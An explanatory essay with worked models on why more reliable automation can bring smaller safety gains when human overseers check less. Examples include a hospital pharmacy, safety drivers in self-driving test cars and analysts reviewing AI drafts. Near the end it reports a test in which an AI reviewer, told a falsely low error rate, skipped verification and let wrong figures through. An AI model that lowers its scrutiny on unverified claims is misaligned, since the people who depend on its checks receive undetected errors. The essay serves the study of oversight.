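# When more reliable automation stops paying off because people over-rely on it

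## Reliability, reliance and overreliance

People supervise many automated systems that can do serious harm, because the systems sometimes fail. Pilots watch autopilots, control-room operators watch the controllers of chemical plants, and programmers review code that a language model wrote. But people tend to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails, so they miss a larger share of its failures. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have debated this effect since at least the early 1980s. Because of it, a more reliable version of a supervised system may reduce harm less than expected.

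In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, a program proposes the dose for each prescription and a pharmacist checks it. The program gets one dose in a hundred wrong, so 10,000 prescriptions contain 100 wrong doses. The pharmacist catches 90 of them and misses 10. The hospital then installs a version that gets one dose in a thousand wrong, which reduces the number of wrong doses to 10. If the pharmacist still catches nine in ten, one wrong dose reaches a patient, and harm has fallen tenfold along with the error rate.

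But at 500 prescriptions a day, she now sees one wrong dose every other day instead of about five per shift. If she starts to skim and catches only half of them, five wrong doses will get through in every 10,000 prescriptions. That would still halve the harm, which is worthwhile, but the program makes only a tenth as many errors as before.

### Terms

The *failure rate*, q, is the share of tasks on which the automated system is wrong or fails. Reliability is 1 − q, which the upgrade to the pharmacy's program raised from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The *overseer* is the person whose job is to notice and correct the system's failures, and the *miss rate*, m, is the share of those failures that the overseer does not catch in time. For example, a pharmacist who finds the wrong dose after the patient has swallowed it has missed it. A failure that the overseer misses and that takes effect is an *escaped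 failure*. Escaped failures occur at a rate of q × m per task. In the pharmacy, that rate was 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, before the upgrade and 0.001 × 0.5, or one in two thousand, after it. A full account of net harm also has to weigh how bad each escaped failure is and the resources spent on checking.

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output, or leaving the system to act, without checking it fully. *Overreliance* means relying on the system more than its failure rate and the stakes justify. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat both as behavior and distinguish overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cited research suggesting that people's misuse of automation may depend on attitudes such as trust. But a tired pharmacist with a queue at the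 counter may approve a program's output without checking it, even if she doesn't trust the program. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the other reasons people rely on a system.

A common definition, which Ibrahim and colleagues also report, counts it as overreliance whenever someone adopts a wrong output or delegates a task when delegation is undesirable. The first half is easy to score in an experiment, but it also classes some sensible behaviour as overreliance. Suppose the pharmacist only spot-checks vitamin tablets, because the program gets them wrong once in a hundred thousand times and a mistake does little damage. When an error eventually slips through, she has overrelied by this definition, even though her level of checking was reasonable given the failure rate and the stakes. She may even check less because she holds a *calibrated belief* about the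 program, meaning that the failure rate she believes in matches the true one. The benefit of a reliability gain can therefore shrink without anybody having made a mistake, and training people out of overreliance would not restore it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is too little monitoring. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) found that definitions vary but generally agree on three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The norm is hard to set. Some researchers infer complacency only when an error has occurred, which, as Merritt and colleagues note, comes close to defining complacency by its supposed effect. Others compare how often people check the system with how often they ideally should, which requires working out the ideal.

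Over-reliance may seldom cancel the benefit of making automation more reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports complacency under multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. Merritt and colleagues add that attending to the manual work may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. The word "complacency" implies blame, which is not always deserved.

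People show automation bias when they follow a system's wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The first is an error of commission. The pharmacist makes one if the program proposes 50 milligrams where 5 is right and she dispenses 50. Lawyers made the same kind of error in a case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, when they filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. The second is an error of omission, as when two drugs interact dangerously, the program gives no warning, and the pharmacist does not check for herself.

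Researchers use the terms "complacency" and "automation bias" inconsistently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied automation's first failure after a run of correct performance. They classed failures involving incorrect advice under automation bias and those involving missing advice under complacency. Merritt and colleagues list omissions, commissions and slow responses as results of complacency. Policy writing uses the terms even more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, ties automation bias to relying too heavily on AI systems in general.

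When counting harm, which failures are included matters more than what they are called. Omitted warnings and wrong doses are both escaped failures if they take effect, but an overseer may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. An upgrade can also change the mix of failures. A new version of the dosing program might almost never omit a warning, while its few wrong doses look more plausible than the old version's did. A miss rate from a study of omissions would then poorly predict what the pharmacist will miss.

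### Origins of the idea

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch whether the automatic control is working and take over when it is not.

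She drew on vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Displaying the correct values on a screen does not solve this, because nobody will watch the screen if the computer hardly ever fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

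Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that the operator must monitor a system installed because it does the job better than he can. The computer may weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, in which case the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable his judgement is if the computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough.

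Even an operator who notices a failure may struggle to take over. Manual skill decays without practice, and so does the ability to recall how the plant behaves. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process; manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. A long period of reliable operation can therefore make the overseer both slower to notice a failure and worse at correcting it.

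She also considered keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system. The same worry applies to *seeded failures*, which someone inserts on purpose to test whether the overseer catches them.

The paper is limited as evidence about reliability gains. Bainbridge did not measure how the miss rate changes as the failure rate falls. Much of her case also compares manual control with automatic control, which differ more in the degree of automation (how much of the task the system takes over) than in reliability. One of the studies she cited found a different problem, in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

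Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. They argued that abuse leaves the operator with a role that is a by-product of the machinery, as in the plants Bainbridge described, and can promote both misuse and disuse. An organisation that blames a careless operator may therefore be overlooking a problem that designers or managers caused.

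Parasuraman and Riley observed that disuse of automation commonly comes from false alarms, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition is present on one occasion in 1,000, and the alarm always catches it but also sounds falsely on one in 100 of the other occasions. The operator hears about ten false alarms for every true one and has good reason to start ignoring them. With a better alarm, the operator might start responding again, which would increase reliance and reduce harm. More reliance after an upgrade therefore does not prove overreliance. Parasuraman and Riley listed reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, along with workload, the automation's consistency and how clearly it displays its state. They were cautious about making predictions because these factors interact and people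 differ widely in how they use automation.

### Three claims

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that returns diminish, meaning that a fall in the failure rate brings a smaller proportional fall in escaped failures. For example, a system's dosing errors might fall by more than half while the wrong doses a pharmacist lets through fall only from ten to five. This requires only that the miss rate rise somewhat as the system improves.

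The claim that returns fall to zero is stronger. If the pharmacist stops checking altogether, she misses all ten of the new version's wrong doses, as many as escaped before. The hospital is no safer, although it may have saved some of her time. For escaped failures to stay level, the miss rate has to rise by the same factor by which the failure rate falls, and anyone who expects this in general needs to explain why it would happen.

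The strongest claim is that returns turn negative, producing a *reversal*, a range in which a lower failure rate leads to more total harm. With the pharmacy's original figures, extra misses alone cannot produce one. The new version makes ten errors, so at most ten can escape, even if the pharmacist checks nothing. If she had originally missed only 5 of the 100 errors, giving up her checks after the upgrade would double the escaped errors from five to ten. A reversal by this route requires an overseer who was careful before the upgrade and becomes much less careful after it.

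The word "irony" has not helped to keep these claims distinct. Bainbridge used it to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes her to mean a solution that increases a problem, which sounds like a reversal. But she closed with the milder claim that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties.

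Each claim needs different evidence. To show diminishing returns, researchers need only show that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, though they add that the effect may arise only when other work competes for attention. Such findings do not establish the other two claims. If the miss rate doubles while the failure rate falls tenfold, the number of missed failures still drops by four fifths. To tell a small return from none, or from a loss, researchers have to measure both rates at two or more levels of reliability, multiply them at each level, and compare the results. To assess total harm, they must also account for how severe the remaining failures are.

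Incident reports can't be used to calculate the share of AI failures that overseers miss, because they leave out most of the failures that overseers catch. They do give good reason to take overreliance seriously. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to identify cases in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as organisations deployed more AI, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents.

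## Calculating the net effect of a reliability gain

Whether a more reliable version reduces harm depends on the rate of escaped failures, q × m, and on their average cost, c. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm per task:

harm per task = q × m(q) × c

The loss c can be measured in money, injuries or hours of repair work, as long as the unit is the same for both versions. The miss rate is written as m(q) because it may change with the failure rate, and there is some direct evidence that it does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents caught hidden defects more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank when the agent got something right between the failure and the defect.

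Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, multiply nearly the same quantities: the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the expected severity of the harm. They hold that organisations can reduce the two probabilities independently, and they consider this separation the main analytical value of their framework. But if overseers relax when failures become rare, reducing the probability of failure raises the probability that a failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah let the probability of harm from a failure vary with the degree of automation, but that doesn't cover the pharmacy, where the program can become more reliable while the pharmacist's formal role stays the same.

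### A worked example

Suppose the program gets one dose in a hundred wrong, and the pharmacist checks carefully enough to miss only 5 per cent of those errors. The hospital then installs two upgrades in turn, each of which cuts the program's error rate tenfold. The table gives the expected results over 10,000 prescriptions, using invented miss rates.

| Failure rate (q) | Miss rate (m) | Wrong doses proposed | Wrong doses that reach a patient |
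|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

When the program's failure rate falls tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the pharmacy becomes slightly more dangerous because the pharmacist's miss rate rises twelvefold. At 0.01 per cent she has stopped checking altogether, but harm is at its lowest because there is only one wrong dose left.

The hospital would probably not notice the rise from five to six. Filling 10,000 prescriptions takes 20 days at 500 a day, and chance would often move a count of five up or down by two. If the hospital skipped the middle version and went straight to 0.01 per cent, it would see a large improvement and have no reason to suspect that the middle version would have done worse than the original.

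### The elasticity condition

For small changes it is easiest to compare percentages. If the failure rate falls by 1 per cent and the miss rate rises by 0.4 per cent in response, harm falls by about 0.6 per cent. The percentage rise in the miss rate for each one per cent fall in the failure rate is the *elasticity of the miss rate*, ε. In symbols,

ε = −(q / m) × (dm / dq)

Differentiating the harm formula with c held fixed then gives

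d(harm) / dq = c × (m + q × dm/dq) = c × m × (1 − ε)

Since c and m are positive, the sign depends only on the elasticity ε. If ε is below 1, a small fall in the failure rate reduces harm, though by less than it would with a constant miss rate. If ε is exactly 1, the fall leaves harm unchanged, and if ε is above 1, it increases harm.

The effect of a reliability gain depends on the relative change in the miss rate, not the absolute change. Suppose the failure rate halves. If an overseer's miss rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, 50 per cent more failures get through than before. If it rises from 40 to 70 per cent, about 12 per cent fewer get through. The most careful overseers' miss rates can rise the most in relative terms because they start lowest.

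For a large change, the average elasticity between an old version (q₀, m₀) and a new one (q₁, m₁) is ln(m₁/m₀) / ln(q₀/q₁). In the table it is 1.08 for the step from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and 0.22 for the step from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. The average over both steps is 0.65, which does not show that the first step was above 1. An organisation that upgrades in small steps can therefore pass through a range where upgrades make the overall result worse, even if the average elasticity from start to finish is well below 1.

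The elasticity can also reach 1 without anyone checking less. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) analysed breast-cancer screening in which a program highlights suspicious features on X-rays for a human reader. They pointed out that the program helps less if it tends to miss the same cancers as the reader. The pharmacy could have the same problem. Suppose 90 of the program's 100 wrong doses are obvious and 10 are subtle, and the pharmacist catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. Her miss rate is 5 per cent. If an upgrade eliminates the obvious errors and she checks as carefully as before, she still misses five of the remaining ten. Her miss rate rises to 50 per cent, and the same number of wrong doses reach patients.

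This is the worst case when an upgrade only removes failures and the overseer remains just as likely to catch each of the others. Escaped failures may stay level, but they can't increase. Harm per task can rise only if something else gets worse. The overseer might check less, or the upgrade might introduce new failures that are harder to spot or more damaging. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also gets an elasticity of 1 in a model of a worker who sensibly spends less time checking as the AI improves.

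### How far harm can rise

The miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, and this limits how much damage a less attentive overseer can do. Harm per task cannot rise, for a given cost per escaped failure, if

m₀ ≥ q₁ / q₀

To prove this, we can multiply both sides by q₀, which gives q₀m₀ ≥ q₁. This means the new version would do no worse with nobody checking it than the old version did with its overseer. Since m₁ is at most 1, q₁m₁ ≤ q₁ ≤ q₀m₀, so the new version lets through no more failures than the old one did.

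For a tenfold gain in reliability, every overseer who already misses at least 10 per cent of failures meets the condition. The pharmacist in the table missed only 5 per cent, so a reversal was possible. Even then, escaped failures can increase by a factor of at most (q₁/q₀)/m₀, which is two in her case.

The bound is much less useful for small gains. Halving the failure rate would leave 50 wrong doses, and a pharmacist who used to miss five could in principle miss all 50. The bound rules out a worse result only if the overseer already missed at least half of the failures. It would be strange for a pharmacist to stop checking entirely because errors had become half as common, but the hospital cannot rule that out without knowing something about her behaviour. With a large enough gain, it does not need to know this. If five wrong doses in 10,000 currently reach patients, a version with a failure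 rate of 0.05 per cent or less cannot let more through, provided that it achieves that rate on the hospital's own prescriptions.

The bound also shows when it is safe to ignore the overseer's response. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their framework with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it deployed faulty software. They put the probability of a failed deployment at 0.98, the probability that a failure would do harm at 0.9, and the maximum loss at $500 million. These are rough figures fitted to a single disaster. They calculate that better testing would have cut the probability of failure to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million. This assumes that the probability of harm stays at 0.9, but the assumption hardly matters here, because the expected loss would have been only $50 million even if staff had stopped watching the software altogether.

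A lapse in oversight would matter more at a firm where oversight is good. In another scenario, Srivastava and Sah assume that kill switches and human approval would cut the probability of harm from a failure to 0.15, for an expected loss of about $74 million. The better testing would reduce that loss to $7.5 million if oversight stayed as good as it was, but only to $50 million if oversight lapsed completely. The firm would still come out ahead, because 0.15 is more than 0.1/0.98, but it could lose most of the benefit it expected from the testing.

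### Errors when the system is right

The formula leaves out the mistakes that people make when the system is right. Strigini and colleagues wrote the full probability of a wrong decision as a sum, with one term for cases where the machine fails and one for cases where it succeeds. With h as the rate at which the overseer errs although the system was right, the rate of wrong outcomes per task is

q × m + (1 − q) × h

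A pharmacist who checks carefully will occasionally "correct" a dose that was right. If she does so three times in 10,000 prescriptions under the original program, about eight wrong doses reach patients, rather than the five in the table. If she skims after the first upgrade and no longer overrides anything, the number falls to six. The reversal disappears because her careful checks had been introducing some wrong doses as well as catching others.

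An upgrade can also raise h. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, considered tools that alert an operator to possible dangers. Making such a tool more sensitive, so that it misses fewer real dangers, usually also produces more false alerts. Dealing with these takes time and attention away from the search for other problems. The operator can then perform worse even on cases where the tool's advice is correct, and without any overreliance. Someone who evaluates an upgrade only by the tool's rate of missed dangers would overlook this effect.

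### Exposure and severity

People may use a better system more often. Total harm is N × q × m × c, where N is the number of tasks, so an increase in N can cancel a safety gain even if overseers remain just as careful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that halves its error rate through better screening but receives three times as many applications because developers are using AI, so harmful approvals rise by half.

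People may also use more reliable automation in riskier conditions. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University writes about cars that steer and control their own speed while a driver supervises. He notes that drivers sometimes leave these features on in conditions that the manufacturer did not design them for, perhaps because nothing went wrong the last time. He also describes an apparent trend of people buying the more advanced systems so that the car can take them home after a night of drinking.

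The advertised failure rate no longer applies when people use the automation for riskier tasks. For example, the hospital might be so pleased with its upgraded program that it starts using it for newborns, whose doses are harder to calculate. The program still gets 0.1 per cent of adult doses wrong, but it gets 2 per cent of newborn doses wrong. If 1,000 of the next 10,000 prescriptions are for newborns, the program will propose 29 wrong doses instead of the ten the hospital expected.

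Some of the harm from extra use would have happened anyway, because people would often have done those tasks without the tool and made errors of their own. If pharmacists working alone get 3 per cent of newborns' doses wrong, extending the program to those doses may be an improvement. Lijo takes the share of finished work that contains an error when people use the tool and subtracts the share when they don't. A negative difference means the tool has improved quality. The harm from new uses of an upgraded system should be calculated in a similar way. But if nobody would otherwise have attempted a task, all the harm from it is new.

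Severity can also rise. Koopman expects drivers to respond more slowly and less accurately when a feature they have come to trust goes wrong. A driver who brakes a second late may hit the car in front at a higher speed. Skills may also fade. In a model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people keep up their ability to work unaided mainly by dealing with the AI's failures, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. A late response that fails to stop the harm counts as a miss, and c should then reflect only how bad the outcome was.

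These changes weaken the bound. Let k be the factor by which use and severity together increase, so that k = (N₁c₁)/(N₀c₀). Total harm is then certain not to rise only if

m₀ ≥ k × q₁ / q₀

For example, if people use a system 50 per cent more and each escaped failure does twice as much damage, k is 3. After a tenfold gain in reliability, only overseers who already missed at least 30 per cent of failures now meet the condition. If k exceeds 10, no overseer meets it, and harm could rise even if the old version had no working oversight.

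The elasticity condition also becomes stricter. Use and severity each have their own elasticity, which is the percentage they rise when the failure rate falls by one per cent. A small reliability gain reduces total harm only if the elasticities of the miss rate, use and severity add up to less than 1. A miss-rate elasticity of 0.5 would meet this condition if use and severity stayed constant, but if each of them has an elasticity of 0.3, the sum is 1.1 and total harm rises.

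### Counting the time saved

An upgrade that does not improve safety may still be worthwhile because the overseer spends less time checking. The net benefit per task is the value of the checking time saved minus any increase in q × m × c.

Suppose the pharmacist used to spend 30 seconds on each prescription and spends 12 after the first upgrade. Over 10,000 prescriptions she saves 50 hours, and one more wrong dose reaches a patient. The upgrade is worthwhile if the hospital would accept that extra error in return for the time saved, which might be reasonable for vitamin tablets but hardly for morphine. Lijo compares work done with and without an AI tool using the "break-even defect cost", the level of harm per error at which the losses equal the savings. In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes on each task but adds three escaped defects in every hundred tasks. It breaks even when each escaped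 defect takes 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

He reports the threshold because he does not want to decide for the reader how much weight to give defects. Time and harm should also be kept separate because they may fall to different people. Lijo observes that someone other than the worker is often harmed by an error that slips through. In the pharmacy, the hospital gains the 50 hours, while a patient takes the wrong dose. A positive net benefit could therefore persuade a manager that an upgrade had made the pharmacy safer when it had only made it cheaper to run. The hospital could also use the 50 hours to check dangerous drugs more closely, which would restore some safety.

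### The valley of degraded supervision

Companies developing self-driving cars test them on public roads with a safety driver, who is meant to take over when the automation fails. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed these tests with the product q × m, where q is the automation's failure rate and m is the rate at which the driver fails to deal with its failures. They argued that a company should show that its driver is alert enough to respond in time and can handle the failures that occur. On their view, it should also show that the car fails in a way, and at a rate, that a person can supervise effectively, so a lower failure rate isn't automatically better.

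Koopman and Osyk divided failure rates into five regions. In the worst, the car does something dangerous every few seconds, and the driver should end the test. When failures are moderately frequent, the driver expects another within seconds or minutes and is more likely to stay alert, so the main risks are that he responds badly or eventually tires. When failures are infrequent, in what Koopman and Osyk called the "valley of degraded supervision", his attention may drift, but the car still fails often enough to be dangerous. When failures are very infrequent, and the car can detect most of them and warn him early, even a fairly disengaged driver may cope. In the last region, the car essentially never fails, and the driver is there in case that assessment is wrong.

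They expected the driver to become less dependable all the way along this scale, so he would be at his worst at the far end, beyond the valley. The valley is still the most dangerous region because the product of the two rates is highest there. Similarly, the pharmacist checks least at a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, but the number of wrong doses that get through is highest at 0.1 per cent.

Koopman and Osyk illustrate the valley with two hypothetical curves, one for drivers who supervise relatively well and one for drivers who supervise less well. With the poorer supervision, there is a range of failure rates in which the test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves show that a valley could exist, but they are not evidence of how deep it would be or at which failure rates it would occur. They also compare the test car with ordinary cars rather than with its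 own earlier versions, and a test car could be more dangerous than an ordinary one and still get safer with every update. Getting out of the valley depends partly on the car's ability to detect its own failures and warn the driver. Adding that ability is a design change that lowers the miss rate directly, and a car that merely failed less often would not have it.

Koopman and Osyk concluded that companies should supervise their safety drivers more strictly as failures go from moderately frequent to infrequent. Their advice makes most sense if drivers start out very good. Koopman's later essay compares two hypothetical cars. The reliable car stops at 999 stop signs in a row and then tries to drive through the next one, but by then its driver has stopped paying attention to stop signs. The unreliable car stops at only half of them, so its driver is ready to brake every time. Over 1,000 signs,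 the unreliable car fails 500 times and the reliable car once. If the unreliable car's driver misses one failure in 1,000, he runs one stop sign in every 2,000, and the reliable car, with its inattentive driver, is twice as dangerous. If he misses one failure in 100, he runs five signs in every 1,000, and the reliable car is five times safer.

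## Predicting how much a rational overseer will check

The reliable car in Koopman's comparison is dangerous only if its driver stops watching for stop signs. One way to predict how far an overseer's checking will drop is to work out how much checking is worth the effort at each failure rate. Real overseers may check more or less than that, but the calculation shows how much of a reliability gain would disappear even if nobody misjudged how much to check.

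Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers need to know the optimal rate of checking before they can call anyone complacent. If an operator's best schedule is to check an automated instrument every ten minutes, she will miss a fault that does its damage between checks, even though she has done nothing wrong. She is complacent only if she checks less often than the optimal rate. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

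*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best division is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive" way, so by this standard they used their attention poorly. In the model described below, the right amount of checking falls as the automation improves, so a drop in monitoring that is a lapse under the first model could be sensible under this one.

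### How much checking is worthwhile

Suppose an AI drafts one-page briefs of figures from company accounts, and an analyst checks each draft before it goes to a client. A share q of the drafts contain an error. Lijo models the analyst's checking with a formula from search theory, which Bernard Koopman (not the Koopman who writes about cars) developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance that she finds it within V minutes is

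1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at 5 minutes, she finds 63 per cent of errors in the first five minutes and 86 per cent within ten.

An error that she finds takes R minutes to repair. One that she misses costs c minutes to deal with later, and c is larger than R. The expected total cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q × [R × (1 − exp(−V/κ)) + c × exp(−V/κ)]

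Another minute of checking costs one minute and saves q × (c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes on average. The saving is largest at the start, when V is zero. If even the first minute saves less than a minute, she should not check at all, which is the case when q is below the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, she should keep checking until another minute saves exactly one minute. Solving for V gives

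V = κ × ln(q/q†)

Her miss rate is then exp(−V/κ) = q†/q, so failures escape at a rate of q × q†/q = q†. When q is below the threshold q†, she checks nothing and every failure escapes. The rate of escaped failures is therefore the smaller of q and q†.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. The table applies his formulas to progressively better AIs. The last column is the total of checking, repairs and losses from the errors that escape.

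| Failure rate (q) | Checking time | Miss rate (m) | Escaped failures (q × m) | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 2.8% | 0.85% | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5% | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 28% | 0.85% | 11.6 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.6 min |

When the AI's failure rate q falls from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the AI makes thirty times fewer errors, but the client receives just as many. The analyst stops checking when the remaining chance of an error no longer justifies another minute, and that point is the same whatever chance she started with. The miss rate q†/q therefore rises by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in q, an elasticity of exactly 1. The only benefit is the time she saves, which is κ × ln 10, or 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, for each tenfold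 fall in q. When q is below 0.85 per cent, she does no checking, so the errors the client receives fall in proportion to q.

Above the threshold, an organisation that wants fewer errors has to change something other than reliability. If links to the source documents halved the time needed to find an error, q† would fall to 0.42 per cent and half as many errors would escape. Higher stakes would also lower q†, because the analyst would check for longer.

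The threshold also fits the earlier bound, m₀ ≥ q₁/q₀. Since m₀ is q†/q₀ here, the bound rules out an increase in escaped failures exactly when the new failure rate is at or below q†. But the analyst needs evidence that the rate is that low. Lijo calculates that she would have to audit 352 drafts, and find every one clean, to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.85 per cent.

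### The cost of overtrust

The table assumes that the analyst knows the true failure rate. Suppose she believes it is q/k, where k now stands for the factor by which she overtrusts the AI. If she still checks at all, she spends κ × ln k fewer minutes on each draft and lets through k times as many errors. That adds (k − 1) × q† escaped errors per draft, each of which costs c − R more than a repair would have. Since q† is κ/(c − R), the extra errors cost κ × (k − 1) minutes. Her net loss is

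κ × (k − 1 − ln k)

With κ at 5 minutes, an analyst who overtrusts the AI tenfold saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but causes 45 minutes of extra trouble, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Undertrusting it tenfold would waste only 7 minutes. The formula applies when q is above k × q†, which is 8.5 per cent here. At lower failure rates, the overtrusting analyst doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller because there are fewer errors to miss.

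Overtrust by a constant factor makes every version of the AI more dangerous, but it does not make upgrades harmful. Escaped errors stay level at 8.5 per cent and then fall with q. For an upgrade to let more errors through, her overtrust has to grow. If she believes the failure rate is q̂, then as long as she checks at all, errors escape at a rate of

q† × q/q̂

More errors escape when the overseer's believed error rate, q̂, falls by a larger factor than the true error rate, q. The elasticity of the miss rate equals the percentage by which q̂ falls for each one per cent fall in q.

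For example, suppose she correctly believes that an old version fails 30 per cent of the time. The new one fails 10 per cent of the time, but after reading the publicity she believes it fails only 3 per cent of the time. The share of drafts that go out with an error more than triples, from 0.85 to 2.8 per cent. The total time lost to checking and errors still falls slightly, from 25.8 to 24.0 minutes, because she spends much less time checking. If she believes the new version fails 1 per cent of the time, 8.5 per cent of drafts go out with an error and the total rises to 52 minutes, about double the old version's.

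### Where the formulas break

The elasticity of exactly 1 depends on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo also tried curves in which the remaining errors get harder to find as the search goes on, and others in which they get easier. With these curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the failure rate, and the rate of escaped errors changed as the AI improved. But for any detection curve, an overseer who believes the failure rate has fallen is predicted to check no more than before and catch no more errors.

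The result also depends on when the analyst stops checking. In the basic model, she plans a number of minutes and uses them all, even after she has found an error. If she instead stops at the first error, checking takes less time on average when errors are common, so she searches harder. Escaped errors then rise slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60 per cent at a failure rate of 30 per cent to 0.84 per cent at 2 per cent. The elasticity is 1/(1 − q), always a little above 1. An analyst with perfectly calibrated beliefs can therefore let more errors through after an upgrade, though the effect here is small.

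In the model, each draft contains at most one error that matters, the analyst never raises a false alarm, and she never runs out of places to look. In a short document, though, she may be able to check everything, which can greatly change the result.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers. The test involved no people, so it cannot show how human overseers behave. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that a smaller language model had drafted. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo inserted a wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups. Its instructions told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile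 if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error.

In 120 reviews, the instructions stated the true error rate. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but in 96 per cent of these reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. When the error rate was 2 per cent, reviewers looked up nothing in three reviews out of four. When it was 10 per cent or higher, they looked up all nine lines every time. Looking up all nine lines caught every inserted error.

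Such a rule can produce a reversal even if the reviewer has no false beliefs. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a reviewer that follows the rule strictly checks every brief and catches every error. At 4 per cent it checks none, so four briefs in a hundred go out with an error. Judged by errors alone, the better drafter has made things worse, but under the instructions' weighting of errors and checking time, the expected loss falls from 27 minutes per brief to 24.

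Lijo also tested overtrust by telling the reviewer that drafts with a 30 per cent error rate had a rate of 3 per cent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. The whole loss came from reduced checking, because the reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

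These results are weak evidence that the model describes even AI reviewers. The instructions stated the costs, and in many reviews the AI simply wrote out the comparison between them. The results are weaker evidence about human reviewers such as pharmacists, who aren't told the costs and who also get tired and bored.

### When a lower failure rate can cause a net loss

Under the strict all-or-nothing rule, errors rise while the total loss from errors and checking time falls. More generally, a lower failure rate cannot leave an overseer worse off overall if her beliefs are calibrated and she bears all the losses herself. She could keep checking as much as before and lose less, because there would be fewer failures. If she checks less, she does so because that reduces her total loss further. Harm may rise, but by less than the value of the time she saves.

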